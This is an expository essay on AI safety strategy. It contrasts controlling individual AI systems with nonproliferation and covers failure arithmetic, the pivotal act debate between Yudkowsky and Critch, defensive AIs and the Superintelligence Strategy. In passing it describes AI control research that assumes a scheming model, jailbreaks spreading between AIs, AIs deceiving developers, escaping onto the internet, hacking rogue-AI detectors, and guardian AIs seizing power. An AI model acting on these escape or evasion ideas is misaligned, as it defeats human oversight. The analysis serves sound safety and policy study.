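# Controlling a single AI system versus halting the spread of AI technology

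## The two goals and how they differ

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work is meant to make a given AI system behave as its developers intend. Some of its policy work is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system, or to keep such systems away from people who would misuse them. The phrase "keeping AI under control" can refer to either goal, but achieving one does not achieve the other. A developer could make its own system entirely safe without preventing a careless competitor from building an unsafe one. If a government confined the most capable AI to one well-guarded laboratory, that laboratory could still lose control of it.

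*System-level control* means making one AI system, or all of one operator's systems, do only what the people responsible for them intend. Developers pursue it through alignment, which means giving a system goals and behaviour that match what its developers or users intend. They also add safeguards that make a system refuse, report or prevent dangerous uses. Monitoring a system's outputs and containing it on isolated computers are also forms of system-level control.

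*Technology-level nonproliferation* means preventing anyone outside a permitted group from building or acquiring a dangerous technology, or delaying them. The permitted group might be a few states, a few licensed companies or nobody.

System-level control is broader than "AI control", a research programme in which researchers assume that an AI system may be working against its developers and ask whether monitoring and isolation would still prevent a disaster. In the method described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), developers assume that the AI will follow the best harmful strategy open to it, build test environments for such strategies, and record how often the AI succeeds and how often they catch it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "the control problem" to mean whether people can still correct a powerful AI, and treats alignment as a separate problem.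 All of this falls under system-level control because it concerns how a given system behaves, not who else has such a system.

### One safe system and no unsafe ones

Evidence about a single AI system can settle whether that system is safe. The claim that no unsafe system exists anywhere covers every system anyone has built, including those known only inside one organisation, and a single counterexample disproves it. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight illustrates the difference with two builders. A careful builder solves the hard technical problem and produces a harmless AI. A sloppy builder admires the result, makes another AI without the same care, and everyone dies, although the careful builder's work did not fail. Stopping the sloppy builder would take something like regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware or mass surveillance. Dynomight regards this problem as largely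 separate from alignment and perhaps harder.

Suppose, for illustration, that each AI system has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe during its working life, and that the systems fail independently. The chance of no catastrophe is then the product of (1 − *p*) over all the systems. If *p* is the same for all *n* systems, this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows.

| Number of systems | Chance of catastrophe per system (*p*) | Chance of no catastrophe |
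|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 50 | 1% | about 61% |
| 200 | 1% | about 13% |
| 200 | 0.1% | about 82% |
| 200 | 0.1% for 199 systems, 50% for one uncontrolled copy | about 41% |

A risk that might look tolerable in one system makes catastrophe likely across two hundred. To restore a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe with two hundred systems, developers would have to cut *p* to about one in twenty thousand for each. The uncontrolled copy in the last row halves the chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the other 199 systems are ten times safer than at the start. Even if those 199 were perfectly safe, the chance would be only 50%.

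Fifty and two hundred are realistic values of *n* for some ways of counting. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted released models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. About two public models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, and the paper forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts give only a rough idea of *n*, because they include models based on size rather than danger and a single model can run as many separate copies.

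The number of systems a policy covers also depends on its target. A *fixed-capability target* covers every system that reaches a set level of ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, however cheap that level becomes. A *frontier target* covers the most advanced systems at any given time. Kumar and Manning project that the number of new models passing a fixed compute threshold will grow each year, while a median of 14 to 16 a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Falling costs make a fixed capability even harder to keep scarce. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that the computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

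### What the independence assumption hides

AI models share training data, training methods and basic designs, so they may also share weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

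Bad forecasts are very different from catastrophes, but if dangerous failures were also correlated, the chance of catastrophe would change considerably. In the extreme case, two hundred systems with a *p* of 1% would either all fail together or all work. The chance of no catastrophe would then be 99%, compared with 13% if they failed independently. However, a joint failure would be much worse than a single one, because no working AI would be left to detect or resist the failing systems.

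The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the chance of at least one failure also ignores how people react to near misses, which is partly why Clymer and colleagues reject it as naive. They consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clearly attempting something catastrophic. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. Where detection is nine times as likely as success, the risk levels off at 10%, however many attempts the systems make. Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts would not be independent in practice, since an AI that escapes detection may learn from the experience. A single developer can adopt this rule for its own systems, but nobody can currently withdraw every AI system in the world, so the 10% ceiling does not apply to many operators unless they agree to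 stop together.

AI systems can also cause one another to fail. Clymer and colleagues include among the dangers a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safeguards) that spreads from one AI to another.

### Three levers

Other people or AI systems may be able to stop some failures before they become catastrophes. If they stop a share *s*, each system's contribution to the risk falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *s*). The total risk therefore depends on the failures per system, the number of systems, and the share of failures that others can stop. System-level control mainly reduces failures per system, while nonproliferation mainly limits the number of systems, especially uncontrolled copies.

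In the illustration, stopping nine failures in ten helps two hundred systems with a *p* of 1% as much as making each system ten times safer. Either change raises the chance of no catastrophe to about 82%. Outside help is far more valuable once an uncontrolled copy exists. Stopping nine failures in ten then raises the 41% in the table to about 93%.

Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of work adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, a company can train its staff to spot them and limit how many employees can open sensitive files. How well adaptation works depends on the *offence-defence balance*, or how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic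 because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Even if he is right about most kinds of attack, Barnett and Scher's concern could still hold, because attackers can choose the kind against which defence is weakest.

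Failures per system and the number of systems can affect each other, so success at one goal can help or hurt the other. For example, Amodei argues that when a company publishes a safety technique, competitors can adopt it, which lowers *p* in systems the company does not run. Some measures serve both goals. Strong security around a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, keeps the model under its developer's control. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) points out that it also prevents reckless actors from stealing and deploying the model. Developers may also be more careful when there are fewer of them. Barnett and Scher argue that racing leaves less room for caution and alignment research, and that each additional capable developer makes a coordinated pause harder.

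A company's success can cause harm. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives a company more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also accelerates the field. Restraint by one company can backfire too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it adds that the situation had not yet arisen. The reasoning holds if a careless developer takes the careful one's place, because the number of systems then stays the same while the average *p* rises. It is weaker if the pause also slows the other developers.

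Whether safety methods spread depends partly on the *alignment tax*, the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Dynomight asks whether the most effective safe AI would be as effective as the most effective AI of any kind. If not, developers who skip the safety work end up with the stronger system. The same worry motivates proposals for a *pivotal act*, a large action in which a controlled AI prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one.

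*Open weights* affect both goals. A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone download, run and change it, which adds an unknown number of systems to the count. Bernardi and colleagues warn that small teams with access to the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply, so a developer's *p* for its own version is weak evidence of the *p* for the copies.

### Misuse and loss of control

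The catastrophe in the illustration could happen in two different ways. In *misuse*, people use an AI to cause harm. In *loss of control*, the AI acts on goals that its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Definitions of misuse vary. Barnett and Scher include harm by incautious users, whereas Bernardi and colleagues limit the word to intended harm and classify unintended harm as accidents.

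Alignment addresses loss of control, but on its own it can make misuse easier. An AI that does what its user wants is more helpful to a terrorist than one that does not. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation whose wishes the AI serves. Anthropic therefore plans for the two dangers separately. Its policy for chemical and biological weapons relies on filters that block dangerous requests and on security against the theft of model weights. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it recommends that developers restrict and monitor what AI systems do inside the company and gather evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

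Nonproliferation, such as keeping a powerful AI away from terrorists, reduces misuse whether or not the AI is aligned. But it offers no protection if the group permitted to have powerful AI loses control of its own systems, which are likely to be the most capable ones.

### Halts, delays and restrictions

A *halt* stops everyone from developing a technology. A permanent, complete halt would keep the number of new systems at zero. A delay holds the number down for a time, and much of its value depends on whether people use that time to make systems safer or strengthen defences. Restricting development to a permitted group lets it continue, so this approach still relies on the group to control its own systems.

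Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, favour a global halt on the most advanced AI. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that work could safely resume, possibly for decades, and they plan separately for a short pause before it. They compare the halt with a US national project, in which the government would race to build advanced AI while keeping it from rivals and terrorists. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both plans, but the risk of loss of control as low under the halt and high under the national project. These ratings are judgements by people who prefer the halt, but the contrast does not depend entirely on that preference, because a national project restricts who has the technology while its own developers go on building systems they may not be able to control.

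Restricting AI technology can be a way to delay its spread. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, but accept that this won't permanently solve the problem of malicious use. They expect it to give policymakers time to make society more resilient. Other writers call this period an *adaptation buffer*.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that Amodei's company, Anthropic, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause delays public access to Anthropic's newest systems but does not bind any other developer.

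## The argument that the first safe AI must stop all the others

A common argument for AI safety research has two premises: AI much more capable than people would be dangerous by default, and careful researchers can find a way to build it safely. The conclusion is that researchers should find that way as soon as possible, and then everyone will be safe. Dynomight accepts both premises for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion because of the sloppy second builder in the previous section's example.

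The argument that one safe AI is enough needs a further premise about other developers. It would work if every later developer copied the safe design, if society could withstand the unsafe systems that some of them built, or if the first safe AI prevented anyone from building an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that survival depends on the last possibility, so whoever controls the first powerful AI must use it to stop AI technology from spreading.

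### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, will kill everyone. Part of the list is an argument about other developers, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The chips for building AGI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
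2. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole world.
3. A developer can stay safe by building only a very weak AI, but a weak AI does not stop anyone else from building a strong one.
4. While only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must therefore use it for a pivotal act that stops all the others.
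5. Any AI strong enough to do this is also strong enough to be dangerous.
6. Developers must therefore learn to control an AI that could kill everyone, and they must do so before less careful developers catch up.

Yudkowsky compares a harmless AI to a sponge to show why harmlessness is not enough. A sponge is very safe, but building one would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He gives the same answer to people who suggest using AI only for some modest, safe-sounding purpose. For example, an AI that improved public debate by posting well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter might be welcome, but it would not stop the careless company either.

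Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI. He imagines an AI that designs and releases microscopic machines to find and destroy these chips everywhere. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether a method would still work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many proposals fail because the resulting AI would be too weak, or because an AI that strong would no longer be easy to align.

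One less destructive candidate for a pivotal act is to have AGI create fast-running computer simulations of human brains and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers. These copies could watch AGI projects around the world and intervene only where one became dangerous. This would spare most of the world's chips, but the AI would still have to solve a scientific problem far beyond present human ability. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act.

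That claim is the most important step in the argument. Yudkowsky supports it by saying that people have searched for a weak pivotal act and found none. He also argues that nobody should expect one to exist, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If people could overcome that resistance with ordinary means, they would not need to wait for AI. This reasoning is persuasive about a single group acting against everyone else's wishes, but it is weaker if many of the others can be persuaded to cooperate, and the main criticism of the pivotal act starts from that possibility. Yudkowsky also does not explain how he reached his estimates of two years and five developers, although the argument needs only that others catch up eventually.

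### How the spread of AI makes control harder

If no other developer could ever build AGI, the first one could keep its system weak, test it for decades and use it only for safe tasks. Yudkowsky argues that the existence of other developers rules out each of these options. The system must be powerful enough for its operators to stop everyone else, and they must do so before another developer catches up.

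Testing becomes harder too. Developers usually train an AI by letting it make mistakes and correcting them. They cannot do this with an AI whose mistakes could kill everyone, so they must train it while it is weak and hope that it still behaves well once it is strong. They also cannot rehearse a pivotal act. Yudkowsky gives the example of burning all GPUs, which developers could not try and fail to do a thousand times because people would notice.

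Developers also can't easily give an AI the abilities for a pivotal act and no others. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that could design machines to destroy chips could probably also design machines to kill people. Its safety would depend on its goals and on constant upkeep, much as a nuclear reactor needs constant upkeep to prevent a meltdown.

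*AGI Ruin* sets a very low standard for how well the AI must share human values. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he considers even this far beyond current methods. Much of the difficulty he sees in alignment therefore comes from how powerful an AI must be to stop other developers. If governments could stop AI development by treaty, nobody would need a pivotal act, and researchers could work on alignment without a deadline. Yudkowsky adds that even unlimited time would not remove the danger, because developers would still have to succeed on their first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone.

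### Earlier versions of the argument

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for the same problem by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some large population, such as AI researchers or countries. A *unanimous* strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. Which of them could work depends on what AI turns out to be capable of.

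| What AI turns out to be like | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|
| Safe AIs can protect people from a few unsafe ones | Most developers |
| The first AI to pass some threshold can either destroy humanity or protect it from every later AI | The first developer to reach the threshold |
| One unsafe AI can destroy humanity despite the safe ones, and no safe AI can stop people from building more | Every developer, indefinitely |

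In the last case, Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed. He compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck, which must eventually turn up the ace of clubs. The chance of avoiding catastrophe shrinks in the same way in the previous section's illustration.

Yudkowsky planned mainly for the case where everything depends on the first developer, because he thought AI would probably improve in sudden jumps. He also thought a local strategy was easier to organise, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change. If the jumps did not happen, he expected people could switch to making most AIs safe. The "pivotal act" he described in 2022 is what the first developer in this scenario must do to protect humanity from later AIs.

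He also wrote that people cannot choose whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, any more than they can choose the speed of light. This seems too strong. The abilities of a given AI may be a matter of fact, but the damage it can do also depends on the defences around it, which people can improve, though perhaps not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why an easily controlled AI makes a poor guardian

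Dynomight calls an AI that protects people from later AIs a guardian, and points out that several popular ways of making an AI safe would prevent it from doing this job. A more capable AI would outwit a guardian with limited abilities. A "genie", which only carries out orders and never pursues goals of its own, would lose to an AI that acts without waiting for orders. An "oracle", which only answers questions, could not even beat an AI agent at a computer game. A guardian confined to a closed computer system could not stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes.

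Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that even if one team successfully confines its AI, this may only delay the danger, because less cautious teams will follow. Yudkowsky similarly argues in a 2008 chapter that AIs designed never to improve beyond a fixed level make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat AIs without such a limit nor prevent people from building them.

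The guardian would need enormous power to do its job. Dynomight imagines giving it control of all weapons systems so that nobody can misuse them. It would also monitor the living world for engineered diseases and release viruses to counter them, without waiting for human permission. Here system-level control conflicts with nonproliferation. Each power that helps the guardian stop other AIs also increases the harm it could do if its developers had made a mistake, and removing human approval takes away a chance to catch that mistake.

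As a compromise, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", which Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes as mildly superhuman and equipped with surveillance powers. It would delay the development of other AIs until people had solved the safety problems. A temporary guardian with modest abilities is less frightening than a permanent, unlimited one. The Nanny could work if it acted while it was still the most capable AI and if its surveillance found every serious competing project. If it missed one, that project could overtake it, because its designers would have deliberately limited the Nanny's abilities.

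Dynomight sees three ways for a guardian to succeed. Its owners could order it to stop anyone else from building an AI, by whatever means necessary. They could hope that its early lead would be too large for any other AI to overcome, though that lead would shrink if its operators kept pausing to check its behaviour while competitors did not. Or the alignment tax might be zero, but developers cannot count on that. The order to stop everyone else depends least on luck, but it amounts to world domination by the guardian's owners, or by the guardian itself if they lose control of it.

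### If nobody performs a pivotal act

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, described what might happen otherwise in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He supposes that researchers solve alignment, so AGI follows the orders of the people who control it. If AI improves fairly gradually, preventing everyone else from building AGI will be difficult, so probably nobody will do it. AGI that can improve itself then spreads to many owners. Each has to worry that another will hide, improve its AI in secret and attack, and whoever attacks first will probably win. Even peaceful owners then have a reason to strike before someone else does. The result is disaster even though system-level control has succeeded and every AI obeys its owner.

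John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that two of Herd's premises conflict. Herd assumes both that a pivotal act is difficult and that the first attacker wins. But an attacker has not won unless it can stop others from building a new AI that displaces it. If it can do that, its attack is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts are not so difficult. Otherwise, attacking first brings no lasting victory, and the incentive to do so is much weaker.

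Both premises could be true at different times. The first AGI might be too weak for a pivotal act, while its successors might be strong enough a few years later, when many groups have them. Both could also be true if a pivotal act were difficult only because it would kill many people, since that might deter a responsible developer but not a ruthless one. Wentworth's objection still narrows the danger considerably, because Herd's argument requires AGI to spread before anyone is strong enough to win. A leading developer that kept its lead would reach that strength first, and would then face the choice that Yudkowsky describes, with competitors only slightly behind.

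The fear of such an attack may be dangerous even if nobody intends one. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that several countries can already launch nuclear weapons. If their governments came to believe that someone was about to take over the world with AGI, the belief alone would threaten human survival, because one of them might strike first. A developer known to be planning a pivotal act would give governments reason to believe this.

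### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known criticism of the pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The usual argument blames the first successful group for allowing those projects to continue, whereas Critch would say that "the world" allows it. He denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force. By force he means methods like hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, ruining them through automated media campaigns, or threatening to do any of these.

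Critch's main reason is that a developer does not have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI, with governments doing the enforcing.

Critch adds that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. The plan requires employees who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with them, and as the team grows, its members will start to distrust one another. If they do obtain a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Staff who leave will spread word of the plan, and other companies will then fear for their property and physical safety. Critch expects this fear to make those companies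 race harder and take more risks, which would raise the chance that someone builds the unsafe AI the plan was meant to prevent. His argument is a prediction about how people in organisations behave, since no laboratory had openly adopted such a plan. He reported with relief that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to endorse the idea.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. One possibility is a non-nuclear device that damages electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to letting AGI developers plan and build these weapons, partly because an AGI that helped them might be deceiving them.

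In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separates the result of a pivotal act from the way of reaching it. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed this system on the world. But several states and companies could each build and install a part of it with the agreement of the people affected, which Critch calls a pivotal process. He expects this to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it does not alarm everyone else. He agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, and sees the danger of any single act strong enough to work as a reason not to rely on one.

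### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds gentler than burning GPUs only because Critch left it vague. Some authority would have to run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, he said. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused to submit, and whether it would remain friendly to its citizens. Another participant in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* added that nobody yet knows how to detect rogue AI automatically, and that a program that could do it would have to be large, complicated and frequently updated. A highly capable AI could probably hack the program and stop it from raising the alarm while the AI moved to computers out of the emitters' range.

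These replies show that nonproliferation is coercive whoever enforces it. They are less effective against Critch's claim that it matters who enforces it. Unlike a company that sabotages its competitors, a government that inspects data centres under a law can answer to courts and voters. If a company carried out a pivotal act without the support of a major government, the nearest authorities would probably arrest its staff and seize its AI immediately. The company would need either political backing, which would make the act more like Critch's process, or enough power to resist the state.

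Several readers of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. People who favour a pivotal act usually know that international regulation would be better, but do not believe institutions will act in time. One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Wentworth noted that governments had failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, even after the COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to its risks. If a pandemic could not bring about a ban, demonstrations by an AI company might not either. The comparison is serious, but a single failure is little evidence of how often governments fail. They have restricted other dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

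Another reply is that a group that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is "safer" only in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself. A disaster may still follow from its refusal. In early 2020, US regulators blocked many COVID-19 tests that they had not approved. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the shortage of testing let the disease spread. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on how likely catastrophe is if nobody acts. People will accept a very risky pivotal act if they think catastrophe is almost certain without one, but not if they think institutions have a reasonable chance of preventing it.

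A reader of Critch's first essay described the disagreement as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with unlimited ability of either kind could do whatever it wanted without the other. Real strategies need some of both, and the less a group has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch welcomed this framing. It also helps explain why Yudkowsky's version of the control problem is so hard. He assumes almost no political ability, so the AI has to supply nearly everything the strategy needs.

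### Could many controlled AIs defend against the others?

A pivotal act is unnecessary if people can live alongside unsafe AIs. One reader suggested to Critch that the first safe AI could help by deploying vaccines against new viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, or helping rivals reach agreements. A safe AI with a large commercial lead might also grow faster than its competitors. The reader then noticed that the alignment tax might let a less cautious project overtake the safe one, and later withdrew the suggestion.

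In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to human survival, examined whether AIs that obey their operators could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. It argued that defensive AIs would have to follow the law, because the people and companies operating them are liable for what they do. A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and pay people to help it. A defensive AI has other advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities. But without the consent of the hostile AI's owner, perhaps only an AI working for the police could lawfully stop it, and only after it had broken a law. Defenders would therefore have no legal grounds to stop a takeover that broke no laws.

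The same reasoning applies to a pivotal act. With enough political support, governments can already block an unfinished AI project without help from AI. Without that support, blocking the project would be illegal. An aligned AI can make enforcement more effective, but it does not give its owner the right to enforce anything. The Observatory notes that legislators could give defensive AIs more freedom, although such laws might endanger citizens. Developers could also hand their AI to a government, which has wider powers to act.

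The Observatory recommends several overlapping defences to make up for the weakness of any single one. It calls this the Swiss cheese model, because each slice covers gaps in the one before it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack must pass four independent defences and that each stops 80% of attacks. Then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of attacks will get through. A hundred such attacks still have about a 15% chance of at least one success, so the risk still depends on the number of hostile systems.

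The layers help only against attacks that have to pass through all of them. An attack that meets only one of the four defences succeeds 20% of the time. The Observatory's related "single domain theorem" states that attackers defeat the whole defence if they can win in one domain and winning there is enough to take over. Its examples of domains include hacking, manipulating people and creating new technology. The theorem is true almost by definition, but whether any such domain exists is an open question. The Observatory suggests that the ability to make an extremely deadly biological weapon might be one. It calls its estimates for each domain speculative and the overall balance uncertain. It concludes that a world with many powerful AIs might still face a threat to its existence even if alignment is solved.

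The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic, because the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much in the past. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, which gave ordinary criminals machines that large companies once lacked. Cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, although weapons changed from swords to nuclear missiles. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers must also defend themselves. Hackers need secure computers and invaders must hold the land they take, so a technology that favours attack does not clearly favour either side.

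This is useful evidence against the assumption that every powerful technology favours attackers, but it is less informative about a single catastrophic attack. Deaths in war depend on politics, alliances and wealth as well as weapons, so a stable average can hide large changes in the balance between attack and defence. Critics of Tabarrok's argument pointed to cannons, which made castles much less useful, and to machine guns and barbed wire, which favoured defenders in the First World War. His explanation also fits states better than individuals. A terrorist who expects to die has nothing to defend, and modern guns and explosives let one person kill far more people than a sword did. Tabarrok allows that AI might cross a threshold that earlier technologies did not, but he thinks anyone who predicts this should provide strong evidence.

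Yudkowsky read the history differently in 2008, observing that guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests and that armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. No shield can stop a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation. In these examples, defenders caught up late or not at all. Humanity survived because the weapons could not kill everyone or because their owners chose not to use them. Neither condition would protect people from an AI able and willing to cause extinction.

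In a comment on the Observatory's study, Herd said that defensive AIs might work against AGI but not against superintelligence, meaning AI that plans and invents far better than any person. He expects defensive AIs to provide months or years of extra safety, which could be crucial. In the long run, he thinks only nonproliferation or a takeover by someone benevolent is likely to work. The Observatory replied that people disagree about the offence-defence balance partly because they imagine AIs of very different power. It recommended preparing for both a world where attackers have the advantage and one where defenders do.

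## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists: the Superintelligence Strategy and its critics

Alignment alone does not stop terrorists from misusing AI, so many people want to keep powerful AI away from them. The best-known plan is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

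The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts. *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. It would require export controls and a way to track chips after they are sold. The paper also suggests security features in the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware.

*Information security* means protecting model weights from theft and leaks. Bernardi and colleagues note that the weights of Meta's model Llama leaked online a week after Meta offered them to researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe security at most AI companies as so lax that a well-resourced state could access their secrets.

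*AI security* means safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack. Developers have to block terrorists without blocking other people who may ask for the same knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing virology knowledge from a model could hinder a bioterrorist, but also a student or a scientist fighting a disease.

| Measure | What it prevents terrorists from doing | Level | When it fails |
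|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Training or running a dangerous AI on their own chips | Technology | Ordinary chips become good enough |
| Information security | Stealing a developer's weights | System and technology | Someone leaks or publishes the weights of a comparable model |
| AI security | Misusing a model that a company runs for them | System | Users get around the safeguards, or find a model with weaker ones |

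AI security controls individual AI systems in order to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. A terrorist may have an account with an AI company and still lack a dangerous capability because the model's safeguards block it. But these safeguards keep the capability from spreading only if every other company with a comparable model has them too. Kyle Chan, writing in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive AI system in either the United States or China. He recommends that the two countries agree on common limits for cyber, chemical and biological uses.

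The three measures are also less like the layered defences in the previous section than they may seem, because each blocks a different way of getting the capability, and a terrorist needs only one of those ways to work. Perfect control of chips does not help if the weights leak to someone who already has enough computing power to run them.

### Why rival states are a different problem

To manage rivalry between states, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any government that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should say what would provoke them, escalate in steps and develop ways to inspect each other's projects, so that the threat slows a dangerous race without starting a war.

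This threat works only if the opponent has something to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres for the most advanced AI cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to hide easily underground. A small group running a stolen model may have no such data centre, and its members may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks also told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. An epidemic could easily spread to the attacker's own population, which matters more to a government than to a group willing to die.

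Rival states therefore have a common interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, even while they threaten each other's AI projects. The Brookings collection, written by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, gives some evidence that people on both sides recognise this. Chan suggests that the two governments share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up an emergency hotline in case terrorists disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, agrees that cooperation is necessary and achievable, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries. The two countries may therefore find it easier to agree on safeguards against terrorists than on limits on chips, which the United States already restricts because of the rivalry.

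### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, replied to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts most of the reasoning behind their plan. She agrees that AI is improving quickly at programming and scientific research, and that at some point this could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or create new biological weapons. She also agrees that some people will try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that the only remedy is a strict regime to keep such AI from spreading.

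She objects that such a regime must target a fixed level of capability, and that falling costs make such a target ever harder to enforce. A policy that targets the frontier can be limited to a few very expensive projects. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox stays just as dangerous after the most advanced models have moved far beyond it.

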